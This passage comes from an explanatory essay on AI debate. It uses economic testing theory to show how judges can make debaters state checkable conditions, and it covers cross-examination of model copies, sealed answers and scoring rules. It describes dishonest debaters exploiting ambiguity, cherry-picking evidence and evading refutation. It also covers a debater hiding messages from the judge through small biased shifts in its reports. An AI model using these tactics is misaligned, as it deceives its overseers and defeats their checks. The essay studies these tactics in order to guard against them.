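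Some refutation contracts do keep ignorant experts out. In the paper's example, based on Popper's swans, the tester observes one swan at a time and pays the expert a small sum, δ, for any theory about their colours. The expert pays a fine of 1 if the first non-white swan appears after at least m white ones. For each theory, the contract sets m high enough that the theory gives this event a probability of at most ε, which is smaller than δ.

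Take the theory that each swan has a 99 percent chance of being white, and let δ be 0.10 and ε be 0.05. The chance that the first 299 swans are all white is just under 5 percent, so m is 299. An expert who knows this theory is correct can expect to make at least 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. An ignorant expert can choose a theory at random, but however they do so, there is some number of white swans for which the chosen theory has at least a 90 percent chance of having a smaller m. If the first non-white swan turns up after that many white ones, the ignorant expert can expect to lose at least 0.80, and will therefore refuse the contract if they judge it by its worst case.

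The swan contract lets the tester decide which finding counts against a theory, whereas the expert chose the "impossible" colour in the urn. This difference may not be a useful guide for debate, because the asymmetry between refutation and verification contracts depends on the data never running out. In a debate that ends, the judge could collect the fine as a deposit at the start and return it at the end if no refutation had occurred. Every payoff would be the same, but the refutation contract would now be a verification contract, which can't screen. With an endless series of swans, there is no last day on which to return the deposit.

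*Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), a companion paper by the same economists, confirms that a deadline removes most of the tester's power. If a test passes a correct theory with, say, 95 percent probability, then for any fixed number of observations an ignorant expert can find a way of choosing theories at random that passes with a probability as close to 95 percent as the expert likes, whatever the data. This result applies to the swan contract too. The contract also catches ignorant experts only if a long run of white swans ends, so it would never catch one in a world where all swans are white.

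One solution is to restrict which theories the expert may propose. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, allow only theories of a kind statisticians commonly use, whose parameters an observer can learn from data. The expert must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. A knowledgeable expert passes this test and an ignorant one can't manipulate it, but no such test exists if the expert may propose any theory.

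Debate restricts its experts even more, because the debater has already made its claim when the opponent asks what would change its view. The debater can still choose the condition but can no longer choose the claim, so a judge can ask how closely the two are connected.

### An expert who can learn more

In the urn argument, the informed expert can only report what it has seen. In 2023 the economists Mark Whitmeyer and Kun Zhang replied that falsifiability can separate informed experts from ignorant ones if the informed expert can learn more before answering. In a simple example from their paper, there are two possible outcomes, and the informed expert can pay for a signal that is right more than half of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 250 and the fine is 600. An ignorant expert who rules out one outcome at random has a one-in-two chance of being fined, so it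 expects 250 − 300 = −50 and stays away.

An informed expert who knows only that both outcomes are equally likely would also expect to lose 50. But suppose this expert can spend 50 on a signal that points to the correct outcome three times out of four. Ruling out the other outcome leads to a fine only a quarter of the time, so the expected payoff is 250 − 150 − 50 = 50. An expert who already knows that one outcome is much less likely can do better without buying the signal. If that outcome has a 10 percent chance, for example, the expected payoff from ruling it out is 250 − 60 = 190. The informed expert can therefore expect to make at least 50.

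The example depends heavily on who can use the signal. If the ignorant expert could buy it at the same price, it would make 50 too, and the contract would no longer separate the two experts. In the congestion dispute, the signal might be a careful reading of the traffic data, which both debaters can usually do.

### Why a dishonest debater is harder to catch

All these contracts are designed to separate people who know something from people who don't. But a dishonest debater may know the traffic data as well as its opponent does and still defend a claim it believes is false.

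The negative results carry over to debate fairly well, since a debater that knows the facts can do whatever an ignorant expert can do, and often has better options. In the urn example, an expert who has seen that there are no green balls declares green impossible and keeps the whole reward. The positive results mostly don't carry over, because the swan contract and the contract with the costly signal both work by penalizing ignorance, which doesn't deter a well-informed liar.

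Debate has a second expert, and economists have found that testing an expert is much easier when there is a rival. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test based on track records can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) presents a test of whether each expert's forecasts match how often events occur, given what the other experts predicted. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes this test no matter how the others behave.

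Both tests need many forecasts, but a debate may depend on a single finding. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) describes a contract that needs only one observation. It pays each of two experts for forecasting better than the other, plus a small bonus. An informed expert expects to earn at least the bonus. An uninformed expert who is cautious enough declines the contract, because the other expert might be informed and win.

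The contract relies on experts being unsure about each other, and Barreras and Riascos point out that two ignorant experts who give the same forecast would both collect the bonus. Something similar would happen with two well-informed debaters. Suppose one claims that the charge cut traffic by at least 10 percent, but both know that the city's counters show a fall of 3 percent. Both can forecast the reading perfectly, so comparing their forecasts doesn't show who is lying. The judge has to look at what the reading implies for the claim.

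### A test for conditions

A finding counts against a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. For any condition a debater names, the relevant ratio is

P(condition holds | claim false) / P(condition holds | claim true).

A condition is diagnostic if it has a high ratio, meaning that it is much more likely to hold when the claim is false than when it is true. In the earlier game, a check of the traffic counters refuted a false claim 60 percent of the time and a true one 10 percent of the time, so "a fall under 5 percent" has a ratio of 6. If the condition holds, the odds in favour of the claim fall to a sixth of what they were. A judge who thought the claim 60 percent likely (odds of 1.5) would then think it 20 percent likely (odds of 0.25).

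A high ratio is not enough, because a safe condition can also have a very high one. For example, traffic is extremely unlikely to double after a city introduces a charge, and even less likely to if the charge is working. Suppose the chances are 1 in 1,000 if the claim is false and 1 in 100,000 if it is true, which gives a ratio of 100. The next table compares this condition with others, using invented probabilities and a judge who starts at 60 percent.

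| Condition | Chance it holds if the claim is false | Chance it holds if the claim is true | Ratio | Judge's belief in the claim if it holds | Judge's belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters show a fall under 5 percent | 60% | 10% | 6 | 20% | 77% |
| Counters show a fall under 10 percent | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 40% | 90% |
| Traffic doubled | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 | 1.5% | 60% |
| Traffic rose at one junction or more | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 59% | 88% |

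A doubling of traffic would be strong evidence against the claim, but it never happens, and the judge learns nothing when it doesn't. So an admissible condition needs a reasonable chance of holding if the claim is false, as well as a high ratio. A designer might require a chance of at least 30 percent and a ratio of at least 3. The exact figures matter less than having both requirements, because each excludes answers that the other would let through. The junction condition in the last row is very likely to hold if the claim is false, but it would probably hold even if the claim were true, so its ratio is too low.

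The ratio required depends on what the judge does with a refutation. If a refutation settles the debate, the ratio should be greater than the judge's odds in favour of the claim. Otherwise the judge rejects a claim that is still more likely true than false. For a judge who is 60 percent sure of the claim, any ratio above 1.5 is enough. A judge who is 90 percent sure has odds of 9 to 1, and a refutation with a ratio of 6 would only bring the claim down to 60 percent, so that judge should lower its confidence and let the debate continue.

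The ratio also depends on what "false" means. If the charge did nothing, the counters might show a fall under 5 percent 95 percent of the time. If it cut traffic by 7 percent, they might do so only 25 percent of the time. A judge who thinks these two cases equally likely would average them to get the figure of 60 percent. The condition has a ratio of 9.5 against an opponent who argues that the charge did nothing, but only 2.5 against one who argues that it cut traffic by 7 percent. In the second case, the debaters should look for a more precise measurement. It therefore helps if the opponent says what it thinks happened before anyone settles on a condition.

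Background facts can also change the ratio. In the growing city described earlier, "a fall under 5 percent" would nearly always be met whether the claim was true or false, so its ratio would be close to 1. A judge who didn't know about the city's growth would think the condition was fair.

Few judges could put numbers on any of this, but they could ask whether they would expect the finding if the claim were false, and whether it would surprise them if the claim were true. The debaters can argue about both points, and an opponent has good reason to point out a safe condition. For example, the objection "Traffic wouldn't have doubled even if the charge had done nothing" is short and requires no knowledge of traffic engineering. The opponent would probably find that point much easier to win than the original argument.

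Some theoretical work supports letting judges rely on their own expectations. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that a tester who starts with beliefs about how the data might behave can usually tell informed experts from ignorant ones, using a test based on likelihoods. But the test rejects informed experts whose knowledge the tester would quickly have picked up from the data anyway. Stewart's experts are again either informed or ignorant, so his result doesn't show that judges would catch a liar.

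### Letting the debater name the condition

The probe's wording lets the debater choose its own condition. One advantage is that a debater that loses by its own test can hardly argue that the test was unfair. This also suits honest debaters with specialist knowledge, who may know of a good measurement that the judge and opponent haven't thought of.

The admissibility test should stop the debater from naming a condition as obviously safe as a doubling of traffic. It will work less well against a debater that has already seen the data. Suppose the city has three separate sets of counters, each of which would refute a false claim 60 percent of the time and a true one 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. To the judge, a condition based on any of them has a ratio of 6. But a dishonest debater that knows all three readings will pick a set that shows a large fall. It can do this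 unless all three sets would refute its claim, which happens 0.6³ = 21.6 percent of the time. With ten sets, all of them would refute it only 0.6 percent of the time.

Such a condition looks diagnostic to the judge but is safe for the debater. An ignorant expert couldn't have found it, so an informed liar is more dangerous here than the experts in Olszewski and Sandroni's papers. If the opponent knows that the other counters exist, it can limit the damage by asking why the debater chose those counters.

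### Letting the opponent propose it

The opponent could instead propose a condition, and the debater would have to accept it or explain why not. For example, the opponent might ask, "Would you drop the claim if the counters showed a fall under 5 percent?" A dishonest debater then can't steer the test towards the one set of counters that suits it.

Now the opponent can choose which counters to use. If it knows the readings from all three sets, it has the same advantage as the opponent that could pick out a bad month from three. The table below compares this arrangement with ones where the debater chooses its own counters or the judge chooses at random. It assumes that someone always checks, and the last two columns use the rule from the earlier game, with the honest side winning 60 percent of the debates that the checks don't decide.

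| Who picks the counters | Chance of refuting a false claim | Chance of refuting a true claim | Honest side wins, both sides face a test | Honest side wins, only the honest side faces a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The debater making the claim | 21.6% | 0.1% | 68.6% | 59.9% |
| The judge, at random | 60.0% | 10.0% | 79.2% | 54.0% |
| The opponent | 93.6% | 27.1% | 86.3% | 43.7% |

If both debaters have to face a test, letting the opponent choose it works best, because an opponent looking for evidence will find far more against a false claim than against a true one. If the dishonest debater can avoid the test, letting the opponent choose works worst, and an honest debater is safest choosing its own condition. So opponents should choose the test only if the rules make it hard to refuse a fair proposal.

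These figures also assume that all three sets of counters provide reasonable evidence. An opponent free to propose any condition might ask whether the debater would drop its claim if traffic had risen at even one junction. By the probabilities given earlier, traffic rises at one or more junctions 95 percent of the time even if the claim is true. An honest debater that accepted this condition while its opponent avoided any test would win 3 percent of debates.

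Honest debaters therefore need a right to refuse. In this case the debater can explain that some drivers detour around the charging zone, so a few junctions get busier even when traffic falls overall. The explanation is true, and the judge can follow it. But a dishonest debater can also refuse, and can always blame faulty counters or unusual weather, or ask for another year of data.

*Claim Validation* (Al-Najjar, Pomatto and Sandroni, 2014) examines this kind of evasion. It begins with David Hume's argument that no amount of evidence can establish a general claim such as "all swans are white". If experts may remain sceptical regardless of the evidence, they can use that scepticism to avoid rejection. If the rules require them to accept that a sufficiently supported claim is probably true, a tester can expose them. The economic case for accepting well-supported claims is therefore that doing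 so makes experts testable, whether or not Hume was right about logic.

An equivalent rule in debate would bar debaters from refusing every proposal. A debater that rejects a proposed condition should have to say whether the finding would be unsurprising if its claim were true, or unlikely even if its claim were false. It should then offer an amended condition based on the same kind of evidence. For example, the debater that objected to single junctions could offer the total across all junctions. A debater that objects to counters in general would have to say what other measurement it trusts. If it trusts none, the judge can reasonably ask how it knows that traffic fell by 10 percent.

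The rule is hardest on an honest debater when a misleading condition looks fair. In the growing city, the debater would have to persuade the judge that traffic was rising anyway before safely rejecting "a fall under 5 percent". Traffic figures from outside the zone could support this, if they exist. If they don't, the judge may well treat a justified refusal as an evasion.

### Letting the judge pick from a list

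If the judge picks a condition at random from a list, neither side can choose the most convenient reading. With three fair entries, the chance of refutation returns to 60 percent for a false claim and 10 percent for a true one. This works only if the list is fair. If the debaters write it, a dishonest debater can add three safe conditions to the three real ones, which halves their chance of refutation to 30 percent. An opponent can fill the list with things like single junctions. A good judge would do better choosing on merit than at random, but a weak one may choose whichever condition sounds most sophisticated.

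Developers could write standard lists of conditions in advance for common kinds of claim. For a claim about the effect of a policy, the list might include official statistics and a comparison with places that didn't adopt the policy. Debaters couldn't influence the entries, but they would learn them over many rounds of training. A dishonest debater could then word its claims so that the standard conditions barely applied to them.

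When several sources are equally good, it may be better to use all of them. For example, the condition could be that at least two of the three sets of counters show a fall of less than 5 percent. That would refute a false claim 64.8 percent of the time and a true one only 2.8 percent of the time. Neither side could then gain by picking a convenient set.

Where there is a real choice to make, the opponent could propose a condition, the debater could accept or amend it, and the judge would have to adopt one of the two versions unchanged. Arbitrators in some wage disputes work under the same rule and must choose one side's final offer rather than a compromise. An opponent that proposed a condition about a single junction would risk the judge choosing a reasonable amendment instead, and a debater that amended "a fall under 5 percent" to "a doubling of traffic" would risk the judge keeping the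 original. The judge would still have to recognise the better test, but comparing two conditions is easier than thinking of a good one or deciding the original dispute.

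## Fixing the answer before it is tested

Even a well-chosen condition can fail once someone looks up the reading. Suppose the debater defending the congestion charge has said that it would drop its claim "if the city's counters show a fall under 5 percent", and the opponent reports a fall of 3 percent. The debater still has three ways out:

- It can reinterpret the wording. By "a fall" it meant a fall compared with similar streets outside the zone.
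- It can dispute the source. The counters miss motorcycles, and the city's cameras would give a better figure.
- It can deny that the finding matters. Traffic was rising anyway, so a 3 percent fall is what a successful charge would produce.

The last excuse would be correct in the growing city described earlier, so a judge can't dismiss every excuse as dishonest. But excuses help dishonest debaters more, because checks refute false claims far more often than true ones. In the small game, the honest side won 69.3 percent of debates when both sides answered concretely. If dishonest debaters could explain away half of their refutations and honest debaters none, the honest side would win 63 percent. If honest debaters could explain away every false refutation and dishonest debaters still half of theirs, it would win 66 percent. With these numbers, allowing excuses helps the honest side more than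 banning them only if dishonest debaters explain away fewer than 22.5 percent of their refutations.

Designers can avoid much of this trouble by making debaters settle what their answers mean before they know where the attack will come.

### Questioning an earlier copy

In the physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often relied on a phrase with two meanings. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning defended the step being challenged. The judge couldn't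 simply rule against ambiguity, because each argument was limited to 250 characters and honest debaters were ambiguous too.

Their remedy was a form of cross-examination. A debater picks something its opponent has said and writes a question of at most 200 characters. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it stood just after making that statement, so the copy knows nothing about the later debate. The debater can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This is fairly easy to arrange with a language model, since developers can rerun the model on the transcript up to that point.

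An example about prime numbers shows why the timing matters. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater narrows the dispute to a claim that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four), and then to a claim that there are two "between 5 and 10". The mistake is hard to spot because "between" is ambiguous. There are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5). If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two primes in that range (5 and 7), but adding them to the first three counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but 7 is the only prime in the range, so the claim of two is wrong.

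The honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater attacks the claim that this range contains two primes. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. The copy has to answer without knowing which attack its answer will allow.

A debater with a flawed argument therefore faces a dilemma. If its copies all give the same meaning, the opponent knows where to find the flaw. If they give different meanings, the opponent can show the judge two contradictory answers.

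The probe can raise the same dilemma. "A fall under 5 percent" could mean a fall from the year before or a fall relative to similar streets outside the zone. A debater that can choose the meaning after seeing both results has the same advantage as one that can pick the most convenient set of counters. Having to choose beforehand removes that advantage, unless the debater already knew both results, in which case all of its copies can choose the safer meaning.

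### What the copies add in theory

Barnes and colleagues also claim that cross-examination greatly enlarges the set of problems that debate can solve in principle. In the idealised debates that Irving and colleagues studied, a judge who can do only quick calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Without cross-examination, debate can't solve problems outside this class, because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript could find the winner by searching through all possible debates.

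They argue that debate with cross-examination can solve the problems in the complexity class NEXP. Solutions to these problems can be too long to write out during a debate, but a computer with enough time could check a proposed solution. Computer scientists generally believe that NEXP is much larger than PSPACE.

The argument concerns a debater that lies about the result of a very long computation. Each intermediate state is too big for the judge to read, so the debater can describe it only loosely, and a huge number of exact states fit the description. The opponent knows the computation contains a mistake but can't tell which half it is in, because the debater can change which exact state it meant by its description of the midpoint.

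Copies of the debater take away this freedom. The opponent can ask a copy from the start of the game for any single bit of any intermediate state. Together, the copies' answers act as a complete, unwritten record of the claimed computation. The opponent uses this record to find two neighbouring states that are inconsistent, and the inconsistency involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the debater gives a different value for one of those bits, the opponent can quote the copy.

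The proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, including how the other's copies would answer. Two copies of a model that have worked on opposite sides of a question may not share all this knowledge. The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw, and it may be unable to if the argument is too large for either side to follow. The result is at most an analogy for everyday disputes. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figures.

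They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium and compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they play different moves. If they choose at random, they will often fail to match, but if they follow a fixed plan, the other team can predict and beat it. A dishonest debater answering the probe can face the same problem. It would gain by naming counters that its opponent hasn't studied, but if it chooses at random, its copies will name different ones. A debater with a true claim and a good condition has less reason to be unpredictable, so the instability should hurt that debater less, but could still make training erratic.

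### Answers that commit to nothing

Barnes and colleagues admitted that a debater might break the rule by being very evasive. If it never says anything specific, the opponent can't use its answers to locate a flaw or show a contradiction. In the iceberg debate, a copy might refuse to say whether "the iceberg" includes the air, or reply that neither option is quite right. They hoped the honest debater could then rephrase the question and show the judge the unhelpful replies, but they still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

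The reply "if drivers' underlying habits proved unchanged" is evasive in this way. Five copies could all give it word for word and pass a consistency test, but the judge could still apply a vagueness discount.

Another response, suggested by Barnes and colleagues, is to limit what an evasive debater can argue later. If a debater won't say whether it accepts some statement C, the opponent can quote the refusal as soon as the debater tries to rely on C. Applied to the probe, this rule bars a debater who says that no counter reading could count against its claim from citing counter readings in support of it. The rule is sound because, if a large fall makes the claim more likely, the absence of a large fall has to make it less likely. A debater can still get around the rule by never mentioning the counters, but it must then defend a claim about traffic without traffic data.

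### What the answer should contain

To close all three of the escapes, a debater's answer has to fix four things: the measure, the source, the threshold and the consequence. The debater defending the charge might write:

> The city's counters recorded how many vehicles entered the zone between 7 and 10 on weekday mornings from January to June. If the average is less than 5 percent below the average for the same months of the year before the charge, I withdraw the claim that the charge cut peak traffic by at least 10 percent.

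The measure and the threshold leave little room to reinterpret "a fall" or "peak". Naming the counters rules out a later switch to the cameras, and the last sentence prevents the debater from saying that the finding doesn't matter. The consequence can also be partial. For example, the debater could commit in advance to falling back on the claim that the charge cut traffic by some smaller amount.

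No answer can anticipate every detail, and the example doesn't mention public holidays. The opponent can cross-examine a copy of the debater, as it was when it wrote the answer, about missing details like this. That is much less work than discovering what the whole answer meant.

Both debaters should write their answers at the same time, without seeing each other's, and the judge should see both before anyone looks up a reading. Barnes and colleagues made debaters move simultaneously because they worried that going first or last could give an advantage. With the probe, the main risk is that the second debater learns from the first one's answer. If an honest debater names the counters on the northern bridges, its opponent can guess that those readings favour the honest side and choose a condition that avoids them. Preventing this is easy with AI debaters, since developers only have to generate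 both answers before showing either one.

Sealed answers create a problem for an honest debater that later discovers a fault in its condition. One solution is to let debaters amend their answers after the judge reveals them but before anyone looks up the result. An opponent could then point out that the city was growing, and the debater could switch to a comparison with similar streets. This works only if neither side has seen the readings. A debater that already knows them could use the amendment period to move to a safer condition, so the judge would have to ask for a reason that doesn't depend on the result.

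### Asking the same question several times

Copies also make it possible to test a debater by asking several of them the same question. Suppose a dishonest debater hasn't settled on a story, and each copy gives its usual answer with probability 0.7. Five copies all agree only about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168), so the test catches this debater about 83 percent of the time. But honest debaters aren't perfectly consistent either. If each copy of an honest debater gives its usual answer with probability 0.95, all five agree about 77 percent of the time, and the test flags it the other 23 percent.

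How much harm this does depends on the judge. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge must assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, and must decide against a debater if there is compelling evidence that it has lied or misled. If the judge treated any disagreement among copies as such evidence, and both sides faced the test, the honest side would win 83 percent of debates instead of 60 under the small game's rule for combining refutations.

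That gain would probably disappear with training, because dishonest debaters would learn to prepare one answer and stick to it. Once their copies are as consistent as honest ones, the test flags both sides equally often, and the honest side wins 56.5 percent of the time, less than it would without the test. The test is still useful then, but only because it forces the dishonest debater to commit to an answer that its opponent can check. Since the test no longer catches many liars by itself, designers should care most about keeping false alarms rare.

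Letting the opponent choose which answers to show increases false alarms. An opponent that can ask ten copies of an honest debater will find at least one odd answer 40 percent of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer. If the judge objected only when fewer than eight answers agreed, the test would flag an honest debater about 1 percent of the time and an improvising one 62 percent of the time.

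The probe is a bad question for this test because it has many truthful answers. An honest debater might name the traffic counters, journey times or a comparison with streets outside the zone. If it is equally likely to name each of these, five copies will all name the same one in 1 of 81 attempts on average. A debater with a settled view should nearly always give the same reply to a closed question, such as "Would you drop the claim if the city's counters showed an average fall under 5 percent from January to June?" If each copy does so 99 percent of the time, all five agree 95 percent of the time. Closed answers are also easier to compare, since nobody has to decide whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. The debaters can ask the open question once to get a condition, and closed questions to test whether the debater who gave it stands by it.

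Readers who commented on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues pointed out weaknesses in this kind of test. Copies can agree on a yes-or-no question by always saying yes, so one reader suggested reversing the question for some of them. For example, half of the copies might be asked "Would you keep the claim?" instead. An opponent can also ask a question so obscure that two honest copies could easily disagree. In the traffic dispute, asking about a fall of 4.99 percent might have that effect, so it is better to ask about readings well away from the threshold.

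Another criticism concerned a version for human players, which Barnes and colleagues had not yet tried. Each debater has a partner who waits outside the room and later answers the question knowing only the earlier part of the debate. If the challenger's partner can tell which answer came from the person outside, the challenger wins the debate. A reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team that expects to win less often than that should challenge. A rule that ends the debate over one odd answer gives AI debaters a similar incentive, because a losing debater risks nothing by asking again.

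### Whether the judge should commit too

The judge could also commit in advance by announcing before the debate how it will treat each kind of answer. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016) prove in *Evidence Games* that, in a large class of situations, the judge does no better this way than by judging afterwards.

Their simplest example is a dean who sets a professor's salary. The dean wants the salary to match the professor's value, while the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but can't invent it. Those with good news show it and receive 90, while those with bad news hide it. The dean therefore pays everyone who shows no evidence the average value of that group, which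 is (0.50 × 60 + 0.25 × 30)/0.75 = 50.

The dean can't improve on this by announcing a salary policy. To separate professors with bad news from those with no evidence, the dean would have to pay more for bad news than for silence, because otherwise professors would keep hiding bad news. But professors with bad news are worth less, so the dean would be paying the less valuable group more. Bringing the two salaries together would always move at least one of them closer to the right value, so the best policy still pays both groups 50.

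Hart and colleagues show with counterexamples that their result depends on all of its main conditions. Several of these fail for the probe:

| Condition | Does it hold for the probe? |
|---|---|
| Every speaker wants the highest possible reward, whatever it knows | Yes, since both debaters want to win |
| Speakers can hide evidence but can't invent it | Only after someone has checked the condition |
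| A speaker can always reveal everything it has, and can pose as any speaker with less | Not when its evidence is too long for the debate |
| For any belief, the listener has one ideal reward, and rewards further from it are worse | Yes if the reward is a probability, but not if it is a win or a loss |
| Speakers prefer the whole truth when it pays equally well, and occasionally reveal it regardless | Uncertain, since training need not produce either habit |

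The most important problem is that a condition isn't evidence until it has been checked. Any debater can say "if the city's counters show a fall under 5 percent", whatever the counters show, whereas a professor whose paper was rejected can't produce an acceptance letter. The debater's answer becomes evidence only when someone reports the reading, or when the judge knows that the opponent checked it and found nothing to use. Any reward the judge promises for concrete answers should therefore depend on the result of a check, because dishonest debaters can give concrete answers too.

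Limits on length cause a different problem. An honest debater whose best evidence doesn't fit into the debate is in much the same position as the most valuable speaker in one of the counterexamples. In that example, three equally common kinds of speaker are worth 0, 2 and 4, but the 4s can't prove what they are and have to pose as 0s or 2s. If they pose as 2s, the listener pays 3 to everyone who claims to be a 2, and the average squared error is 2/3. If they pose as 0s, the listener pays everyone 2, and the error is 8/3. Both outcomes are stable, so the listener can secure the better one by announcing a policy of paying 3 to anyone who claims to be a 2 and nothing to anyone who claims to be a 0.

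Win-or-lose rewards also undermine the result. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, considers a regulator that must approve or reject an aircraft design. Half of all designs are bad, and the manufacturer of a bad design has evidence of the fault two times out of three. The regulator approves a design only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the design is good. If manufacturers reveal every fault they know about, a silent manufacturer's design is good with probability 3/4, so the regulator approves it and manufacturers can gain by hiding faults. If they all hide faults, the probability drops to 1/2 and the regulator rejects every design. Hiding then gains nothing, so manufacturers with even a slight preference for the truth go back to revealing faults. So no equilibrium exists in which manufacturers tell the truth whenever lying wouldn't help them.

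This example doesn't show that the regulator should commit in advance. A promise wouldn't help here, because any rule that approved silent manufacturers would let through too many bad designs. As Hart and colleagues explain, the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown that when a listener can only accept or reject, the listener can get the outcome of the best announced policy in equilibrium without announcing anything. But there may also be worse equilibria, and no good reason to expect the better one.

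In a win-or-lose debate, the judge's announcement may mainly help by steering debaters towards a good equilibrium. In the small game, for example, fixing a vagueness discount of 14 points from the start would keep both sides from getting stuck on vague answers. If training would have led to concrete answers anyway, the announcement would add very little.

A weak judge has another reason to commit. The dean in the example draws the right conclusion from whatever the professor shows, and no professor can talk the dean out of it. In AI debate, a skilled debater may well persuade the judge to overlook a refutation. Making the stated consequence binding protects the judge from such mistakes, which don't arise in the theorem.

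The rule doesn't have to be absolute. Hart and colleagues argue that courts should be free to draw conclusions from a defendant's silence. They cite a 1994 English law under which suspects may harm their defence by relying in court on something they didn't mention when questioned. Under a similar rule for debate, a debater could object to a reading later, but the judge would be instructed to distrust any objection that the debater could have raised when it sealed its answer. The judge would still consider an objection from an honest debater that learned of the city's growth only after sealing its answer.

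### What accurate answers can still convey

Commitment prevents a debater from changing what its answer means, but the debater can still choose among several accurate answers. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but also aims to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can choose evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also suggests poor maintenance. The judge then comes to believe the maintenance claim, which nobody has argued against.

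An answer to the probe offers the same opportunity. A debater that wants the judge to distrust the mayor could say it would change its view "if the counters that the mayor's office refused to publish until March show a fall under 5 percent". This could be as diagnostic as the same condition without the remark about the mayor, and the remark could be true.

The formal model in the paper is much narrower. One debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and its opponent can dispute any report. The judge then checks the disputed step by sampling. Because samples vary, the rules have to tolerate small errors. The debater can use this tolerance to send a signal, shifting every report slightly up for one answer to the hidden question and slightly down for the other. In the simplest case, shifts of less than 1/2,400 change the debater's chance of winning by no more than about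 1.3 percentage points.

The amount of information the code is guaranteed to convey grows with the number of rounds and the square of the shift. With shifts of 1/2,400, the guaranteed amount keeps growing until about 5.8 million rounds. The theorem is about very long computations, and a debate with ten exchanges would probably reveal little through such shifts. Word choice leaves far more room for a hidden message, but the theorem doesn't measure it.

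To limit the code, Holland and colleagues let the opponent claim that the reports have shifted in one direction over a window of recent rounds, as well as dispute a single report. Honest errors tend to cancel out when the judge averages them, but a constant shift doesn't. In their theorem, a debater that reports without a shift wins at least 60 percent of the time when its claim is true, while one whose shift is large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1 percent of the time.

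Longer windows reveal smaller shifts, but halving the detectable shift requires a window four times as long. To catch shifts of 1/4,800 instead of 1/2,400, the window has to cover 1,024 rounds. By the paper's formulas, the judge then needs about 2,600 times as many samples as it would to check a single report. The debaters do no extra sampling in each round.

The check also detects only shifts that persist in one direction. A debater could move its reports up in odd rounds and down in even rounds to convey one message, and reverse the pattern to convey another. The average shift would stay close to zero in both cases. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee limits the strategy they studied but doesn't rule out hidden information in the transcript.

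Developers could look for the same kind of drift in answers to the probe by comparing a debater's choices across many debates. Suppose that in each of 20 debates, a debater could choose between two equally diagnostic conditions, one of which made the mayor look bad. A debater with no preference would choose the damaging condition 18 or more times with a probability of about 0.0002. A judge who sees a single debate can't notice such a pattern. To detect it, developers would have to record the rejected conditions as well as the chosen ones.

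## Scoring the answer

Once a debater has fixed its measure, source, threshold and consequence, the rules could also require it to tell the judge how likely it thinks the condition is to hold. The debater defending the congestion charge might give a 10 percent chance that the city's counters will show a fall under 5 percent. After someone looks up the reading, developers can compare it with the forecast and adjust the debater's reward. With the right formula, the debater gets the best score by giving its real probability, even when that probability is embarrassing.

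### Why the real probability costs least

A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) recounts that meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s to encourage truthful forecasts. The best-known one uses the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10 percent has a loss of 0.9² = 0.81 if the condition holds and 0.1² = 0.01 if it doesn't.

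Let p be the debater's real probability and q the one it reports. Its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The debater's report has no effect on p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when the debater reports its real probability and positive otherwise, so any misreport raises the expected loss.

In the small game, a check refuted a true claim 10 percent of the time and a false one 60 percent of the time. An honest debater with a true claim forecasts 10 percent and has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A dishonest debater that forecasts 60 percent has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it also concedes the point by telling the judge that its claim will probably fail. If it forecasts 10 percent instead, its expected loss rises to 0.24 + 0.5² = 0.49.

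The forecast concerns what the check will report, so an honest debater can allow for faulty counters.

Language models can learn to forecast under this rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on the stated confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62 and 63 percent. On other kinds of question, the gap was 21 points compared with 46, so the skill carried over only partly.

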